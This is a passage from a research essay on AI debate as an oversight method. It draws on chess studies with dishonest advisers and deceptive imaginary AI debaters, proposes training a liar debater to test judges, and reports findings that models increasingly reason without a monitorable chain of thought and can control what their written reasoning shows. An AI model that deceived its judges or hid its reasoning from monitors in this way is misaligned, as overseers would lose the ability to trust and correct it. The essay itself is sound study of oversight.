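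Cui and colleagues measured how much a partial argument helps. A language model described in plain English an engine's strategy for 30 puzzles, and 30 university students played puzzles with no help, with the model's description or with the solution from a chess book. In one version, the opponent always played the engine's top reply. In the other, the opponent tried the engine's top three replies and continued with the one that the student handled worst. The table gives the average winning chance at the end. Perfect play would have given 72%.

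| Help for the student | Opponent plays the expected reply | Opponent looks for a weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
| Solution from a chess book | 57% | 53% |
| Description by a language model | 60% | 51% |

The model's descriptions added about 15 points on the expected line but only about 8 when the opponent looked for a weak spot. The book's solutions lost less of their benefit, but scores varied so much between students that the final two-point gap may be due to chance. The last column is the better guide to debate, because Bob would choose the reply that causes the most trouble.

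General principles may help even less than a line of moves. On a separate set of 100 puzzles, Cui and colleagues gave the language model o3 a list of each puzzle's themes, such as "fork" or "king safety". Its average winning chance was 61%, compared with 62% with no help. With the engine's moves and the main replies to them, its average rose to 85%.

### Players with dishonest advisers

Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study how people should treat advice from a superhuman system that they can't trust. A player would get an adviser that secretly wants them either to win or to lose. Hostile advisers would be common enough that ignoring all advice works better than following all of it. The player would choose a move, hear the advice, and then either keep the original move or switch. Researchers could then measure how likely it must be that an adviser is friendly before listening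 to it helps the player. A threshold of 40% rather than 20% would mean that people can get less out of a system they distrust.

Miller and colleagues also suggested, but didn't run, an experiment in which a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. They expected the friendly adviser to struggle too, because the best move may look strange and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

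Volunteers later tried something similar with human advisers, under the name Deception Chess. In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and had three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose to a chess program rated about 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

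The player won without working out whom to trust. The dishonest advisers began with good advice to gain the player's confidence, and one of them talked the player out of a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. The program then made several mistakes, which left the dishonest advisers little chance to do harm. Late in the game, the honest adviser suggested a sound move that looked like a sacrifice, and the player rejected it as suspicious.

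The other dishonest adviser recommended a pointless king move, which everyone else called terrible without giving a concrete refutation. An honest adviser who believed in the move would have had no reason to give it up, so the liar felt obliged to keep defending it. This might help a judge, because it shows that an unexplained judgment can commit a liar to a position, at least when the same recommendation keeps coming up.

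The gap in skill was wider in the second game, which the player lost. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The advisers could hardly discuss lines of more than a move or two, so they argued from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify suggestions. Short of time, the player made the decisive mistake on a dishonest adviser's recommendation, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder. The player had also struggled with chess notation and mistakenly thought that only one adviser was lying. One game at each level is too few to tell whether the wider gap caused the loss.

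A full game also gives the player a small track record, because they can see how earlier advice turned out. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis removed that help by asking readers to choose a single move. They first read an exchange, written entirely by Willis, between two imaginary AI systems, one truthful and one deceptive.

In one of these debates, which had a fixed text, all three readers who answered, including one rated 2100, chose the move that the deceptive side recommended. The two moves were close in strength, so we can learn little from the choice itself, but one reader's reasoning is more informative. This reader at first favored the truthful side, then abandoned it because that side defended its move with a long line that was impossible to check and therefore seemed deceptive.

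In the other debate, readers could question both sides. The truthful side recommended a move worth +2 to White, and the deceptive side recommended one worth −2. One reader questioned both sides carefully and even pretended to have decided to ignore them. The reader then chose the −2 move, 75% confident that the deceptive side was trustworthy. By the Lichess formula, that choice lowered White's winning chance from 68% to 32%.

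The deceptive side had said that Black couldn't safely capture a certain pawn, because White would then win material. White does win material in that line, but Black ends up winning. The reader never asked the truthful side about this claim, and Willis's rules didn't let either side respond to the other. In a real debate, the truthful side could have attacked the claim without being asked. But that might not have been enough, because the reader later followed the line with an engine for six moves by each side and still couldn't see why Black was winning.

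Willis concluded that arguing over specific lines of play wouldn't settle such disputes, because there are too many possible continuations, and that both sides could appeal to general principles equally well. This plausibly explains what went wrong, but it is based on one person's writing and a handful of readers.

### What goes on inside the network

The truthful side might do better if it could find out why a network prefers a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network, running it without any search. The network's output covers only the next move, but a simple program trained on its internal activity could also identify the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues also found that, in more than 10% of puzzles, changing a single number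 inside the network, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the probability it gave to the right move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%.

They chose only puzzles that require looking ahead, keeping 22,500 out of 900,000, so the network may not look ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines at once, but the results varied strongly from position to position. Some of what looks like intuition in a chess network is therefore closer to compressed calculation, and a debater with the right tools might be able to write out part of that calculation.

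But the calculation doesn't always decide the network's answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of them end in checkmate. The later layers tended to favour safe moves over sacrifices, and when the researchers pushed the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

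The network has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. An opponent could use that contradiction in a debate without understanding anything else about the network.

Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela's evaluations that even a beginner could recognise. They let Leela search 400 positions per evaluation and compared its evaluations of equivalent positions. For example, rotating the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and neither king can castle. In 200,000 positions of this kind, rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's expected score by more than 5 percentage points 6.1% of the time, and by more than 25 points 0.09% of the time. Swapping the two players' roles in 400,000 positions from a database of real games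 rarely made a difference, but rotation and mirroring changed the winning chance by up to 69 points.

Eight times as much search cut the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, which fits what happened with adversaries in Go. Bob could show the judge two diagrams of what is really the same position, with very different evaluations, but most positions pass this test.

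### Putting an engine's judgment into words

Cui and colleagues quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Language models with access to an engine might supply the missing explanation. Three papers from 2026 show how much progress these models have made.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into small claims and checked them with chess software. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the claims wrong without such tools and 9.2% wrong with them. The tools improved its ability to spot bad moves much more, raising its score from 12.5 to 97.6 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. The model could therefore repeat the software's verdict almost perfectly, but its explanations remained unreliable. The best system tested,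 Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, mentioned only 60.9% of the ideas in expert commentary on the same moves.

Judging an explanation is also hard. In an example from Hebbar and colleagues, an AI judge without the software gave a piece of commentary 4.9 out of 5, although two of the commentary's three main claims were false.

An explanation can also be true but irrelevant. Press and Golubev (*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026) gave eight language models positions that arise after a good move and after a worse one, and asked which features distinguished the two groups. Stockfish had supplied the positions, so the models didn't have to calculate. "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true of every good position in the sample and still have nothing to do with the advantage. To catch such answers, Press and Golubev tested the features on new positions, including some in which the good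 line goes wrong late.

A feature's score was its accuracy on whichever type of new position it handled worst. When the models were asked directly, their features averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. Press and Golubev's method, which keeps only features that are more common in winning positions generally, raised this to between 17.4% and 29.6%. This scoring is harsh because a real feature often gives the same answer for a whole group of similar positions, and scores zero if that answer is wrong. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, because the results in each group would be mixed. Even so, the models' explanations clearly don't carry over well to new positions.

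Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two approaches. They preferred the new method in 59.9% of 232 judgments, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time. A debate decided by which explanation sounds better would therefore give unreliable verdicts even with expert judges.

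*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects a Leela network to a small language model. The resulting system, QUEEN, recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains both. Over 32 games it reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. In ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided serious mistakes 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 66.6% of the time. So in about three ordinary positions out of ten, QUEEN supported an acceptable move with a faulty line, which a dishonest opponent could attack.

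QUEEN's use of chess concepts scored 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues say QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network because of "verbalization debt", the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in language. QUEEN's explanations also don't really give Leela's reasons, since the two chose different moves 53.8% of the time in 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value.

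### Teaching grandmasters by example

People can sometimes learn from a network without an explanation in words. The program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have. They searched the network for patterns that distinguish AlphaZero's chosen lines from inferior ones, and kept those that another AI system could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games.

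Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero first attacks with a bishop. After Black pushes a pawn in reply, AlphaZero retreats the bishop to the square where a human player would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to that square, but understood the reason for attacking first after studying AlphaZero's lines.

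The percentages imply that the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Some of that gain could come from easier puzzles or from practice, because no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on one concept before the lesson, but missed it in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. The 2025 journal version of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* says, slightly more cautiously, that the results "suggest" an improvement.

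If the improvement is real, a judge could pick up part of a learned heuristic from examples and use it to assess a debater's claim. But these judges were among the best players in the world, and they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles. A beginner would probably learn much less from the same lines.

### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies compares a debater's arguments with a debater's track record, and chess would make that comparison fairly easy. An ordinary club player would judge which of two moves is better. Two language models backed by the same engine would debate, one assigned to the better move and the other to the worse one. Irving and colleagues also assigned the honest and dishonest roles in advance in their early experiments, reasoning that if honesty wins against any liar, training debaters to win should make them honest.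 The liar should therefore be trained to persuade judges of this kind, since an unpractised liar would make debate look safer than it is.

Before the debate, a chess network would evaluate both moves without any search, and the researchers would seal the result. The judge would then work under one of four conditions:

- no help
- the debaters' arguments only
- the network's evaluation and its record on similar positions only
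- both the arguments and the record.

A deep search, or an endgame table where one applies, would show which move was better. The comparison is only informative if the network is sometimes wrong. Suppose it prefers the better move in 800 of 1,000 test positions. A judge who always follows it is right 80% of the time. If arguments persuade the judge to overrule half of the 200 wrong evaluations, the judge gains 100 correct answers. But if they also persuade the judge to overrule one in eight of the 800 right evaluations, the judge loses 100, and accuracy stays at 80%.

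The researchers should limit how many half-moves a debater can quote, perhaps to four, and repeat the experiment with longer limits. If arguments help only when the limit is long, the debaters are winning by playing the game out. The test should include both positions with a short winning line and endings that take dozens of moves to win, because an honest debater has a compact argument only when the winning line is short. In some rounds, a debater should choose the position, to show how well the network's record holds up when an opponent can look for its weaknesses.

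Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the human trials so far. It would need about 290 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80%, and about 900 to detect one from 80% to 85%. Including judges with different ratings would show whether arguments lose their value as the gap in skill grows, which two games of Deception Chess could not show.

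Chess would still make track records look more useful to a judge than they would be in some other fields, because a computer can score thousands of a network's evaluations overnight. A forecaster who makes claims about new governments may have only 20 past cases to show the judge.

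## How much of what AI systems know comes without an argument

A judge who listens only to arguments will lose little if only a few of an AI system's answers depend on intuition, but will miss most of what the system knows if most of them do. The share of answers that depend on intuition is hard to measure, and the evidence so far is mixed.

### An argument that exists and an argument someone can write

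According to the factored cognition hypothesis, what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps an enormously long one, in which a person could understand each step. In other words, a large enough group of people could work out the answer if each handled one small question and passed the harder parts on to others. In its strongest form, the hypothesis covers nearly everything a model knows. Barnes and Christiano consider it plausible for "a substantial proportion" of that knowledge.

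They also believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out a case that a layperson could verify. The two beliefs are compatible, because an argument can exist but be too long for anyone to write. The extended Church-Turing thesis doesn't settle the matter, since the long argument it implies may only be a record of the machine's calculations.

Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust their concepts because of experience, not because they derived them from simpler principles. For example, a physicist solving a problem about a spinning skater may ignore friction only because it has never mattered in similar problems, while a layperson would need a reason why it doesn't matter here.

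A model could have the same difficulty in two ways. The argument a person can follow may use concepts so unlike the model's own that the model couldn't find a mistake in it. Or the model may be able to find mistakes in the argument but unable to convince the judge that it can. Debate therefore depends less on how many answers have an argument in principle than on how many have one that the debaters can produce and defend.

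### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text, classify summaries as flawed or not, and describe the flaws. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the correct criticism was that the story takes place in a video game. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working without them.

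Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the models could describe the flaws they detected. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised each answer and a person judged how serious the criticism was. If the estimates pick better answers than the criticisms do, the model is detecting problems that it doesn't put into words.

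For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did, by about the same margin for small and large models. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle. The criticisms did better on six-digit addition and a reading test, possibly because someone checks each criticism, so a model can try out ones it isn't sure about.

The logic puzzle shows that this gap isn't a direct measure of unarguable knowledge. The models had to set several variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Every wrong answer breaks at least one condition, so a one-line criticism always exists. Yet the models sometimes detected that an answer was wrong without naming the broken condition.

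Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a summary's author from the style and know that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. It could then be right that a summary is probably flawed without knowing what is wrong with it. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't help when a model can't put a problem into words, and that the gap between the problems a model can detect and those it can explain might stay large even after much more work.

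These models learned only by imitating people's demonstrations, so the results may not hold for current systems. Newer systems have shown something similar, though not in a repeat of the 2022 measurement. Kenton and colleagues' Bob learned to recognise correct solutions more easily than it learned to convince the judge of them, and the chess system QUEEN sometimes supported an acceptable move with a faulty line of moves.

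### Solving problems without writing anything down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can serve as a first draft of an argument. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their initial training on text improves, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

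Reasoning that nobody wrote down can still have steps. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head can write out the steps afterwards, and Jenner and colleagues found signs of future moves inside a chess network that outputs only the next move. So these findings don't show that the models' answers lack arguments.

Arguments are harder to get when Alice can solve a problem silently. If she has to write to solve it, Bob can look for mistakes in what she wrote. Otherwise she has to compose an argument afterwards, and it may have little to do with how she found the answer. The factored cognition hypothesis allows for arguments composed this way, but Alice may then be no better than Bob at finding a flaw in her own argument.

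### Mathematics that others could check

In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems and supplied arguments that people could verify. This is the best evidence that even very advanced knowledge can come with an argument.

One of these problems was the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn each list of *n* numbers into another. The conjecture is, roughly, that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, 2026) describes a counterexample for *n* = 3 that the AI model Fable helped to find. The map's formula takes three lines, and a brief calculation confirms that it keeps neighbouring points apart. Anyone can use the formula to check that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to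 (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. For the map to keep neighbouring points apart, 1,329 coefficients in the calculation have to cancel out, but a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. A geometric explanation of why the example works came only later. So a judge could have been certain the conjecture was false without learning anything about where to look for such examples.

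The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows hardly faster than *n* itself. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture using algebraic number theory. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof that all nine worked through. It shows that some arbitrarily large sets of points have at least *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs. In their explicit example, *ε* is about 6 × 10^−38, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

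*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system reached the same central idea without internet access. The system worked in 15 rounds, carrying written partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. So it could put at least some of what guided its search into words.

### Why checkable results can mislead

These successes don't show how much AI systems know without an argument, because mathematicians accept a result only when it has a proof. Suppose a model has hunches about 1,000 open problems and 900 are right, but it can prove only 50 of those. Mathematicians would see the 50 proved results, and the other 850 correct hunches would go unnoticed.

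Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Testing three points in a formula takes a few minutes, and a computer can check a much longer proof once somebody has written it in a formal language. Developers can therefore reward a model for every proof that passes, which gives it a lot of practice at turning hunches into proofs. Nobody can check the reasons behind a political forecast in the same way.

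Even a proof does not always meet Barnes and Christiano's standard of an argument that a layperson could verify. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Debate might still help a judge who knows far less by leading them to one disputed step.

The unit distance problem also shows that experts' intuition can be wrong. Most experts seem to have believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. He knew that the conjecture implied a related one, which other mathematicians had since proved, so he expected that somebody would eventually prove this one too. Barnes and Christiano's claim is about justified confidence, and experts can't always tell whether their own confidence is justified.

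### Research taste

Before the model had a proof, it had only an idea about where to look. Its chain of thought suggests that very complicated algebraic constructions might be a source of counterexamples, and adds, "Number fields deserve a closer look." (A number field is an extension of the ordinary fractions, made by adding numbers such as √2.)

Suppose Alice and Bob had debated in April 2026 whether to spend a month on number fields, with Alice in favor. Bob could have said that Erdős believed the conjecture and that nobody had improved on his construction in 80 years. Alice was right, but she would have had little to say in reply. Thomas Bloom writes in Alon and colleagues' paper that a mathematician might have started in this direction and then dismissed it as hopeless.

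The ability to choose promising problems and approaches is often called research taste. It lies between chess intuition and mathematical proof in how fully it can be justified by argument. A researcher can usually give some reasons for a choice, but they seldom settle beforehand whether it is a good one. The results may eventually show that, and TasteVal uses such results to score models.

Gowers describes a way to measure how much guidance a proof requires. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints and asks for the shortest series, measured in bits, that would let the expert reconstruct the proof. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, so if the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is something like

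2^*k* + *t*.

If the hints total ten bits, there are about a thousand possibilities to try, and if they total thirty, there are about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. Gowers's impression is that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length.

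If he is right, Alice's taste supplied only a small amount of information, though people had gone without it for decades. When there are few possibilities and each attempt costs little, a judge who can't assess such a hunch could sometimes just try several directions. That doesn't work with a billion possibilities or experiments that cost millions of dollars each.

### Arguing about a proof the judge can't see

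Jacob Pfau proposed his textbook test as a stand-in for research advice of this kind. Suppose the question is whether a book uses the fact that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The book actually uses Euclid's proof, which shows that multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list.

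Bob, who has to argue for "yes", presents Leonhard Euler's proof, which does use the sum and is also correct. Alice replies that Euclid's proof is shorter and easier for beginners. Bob says that the book is about infinite sums, so Euler's proof fits better. The judge can check every line of both proofs and still not know which one is in the book. (The judge mustn't be able to check quotations from the book, because then there would be nothing left to argue about.)

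The choice of books would matter a lot. If 80 out of 100 books use the standard proof, a judge who always bets on it will be right 80% of the time without hearing a debate. If only half do, that strategy will be right half the time, and a judge who did much better would have to be learning something about the particular book from the debate.

In Pfau's version, the debaters know the answer because they have read the proof, so the test shows whether arguments about naturalness can convey what they know, but not whether they have good taste. To test their taste as well, researchers could hide the proof from the debaters too and have each record a sealed guess before learning which side to argue. If the guesses were right 85% of the time and judges were right 84% of the time after the debate, the arguments would be conveying nearly everything the debaters knew. If judges were right only 60%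 of the time, most of the debaters' advantage would be lost.

### What would count for each view

A broader experiment could use questions from a system's ordinary work, whether or not it can prove its answers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are right. Alice would then defend each answer against Bob, in arguments of up to 10, 100 or 1,000 steps.

The factored cognition hypothesis would gain support if, as the limit rose, judges came to accept nearly all of the 900 right answers and still rejected most of the 100 wrong ones. Barnes and Christiano's view of experts would gain support if judges accepted, say, 300 of the right answers and longer arguments added hardly any more. Barnes has urged researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline. A rise from 300 to 400 would not meet that standard,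 because judges would still not accept more than half of the answers the system gets right.

If the number stopped rising, researchers would still have to find out whether the arguments didn't exist or the system couldn't find them, as when Saunders and colleagues' models missed the broken condition in a logic puzzle. They could later give the same questions to a stronger system. If it found short arguments for many of the remaining answers, the earlier system's limits were at least part of the reason the number stopped rising.

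The experiment could only include questions whose answers the researchers can learn. Good arguments may be rarer for the questions it leaves out, so the experiment would probably make debate look more complete than it is.
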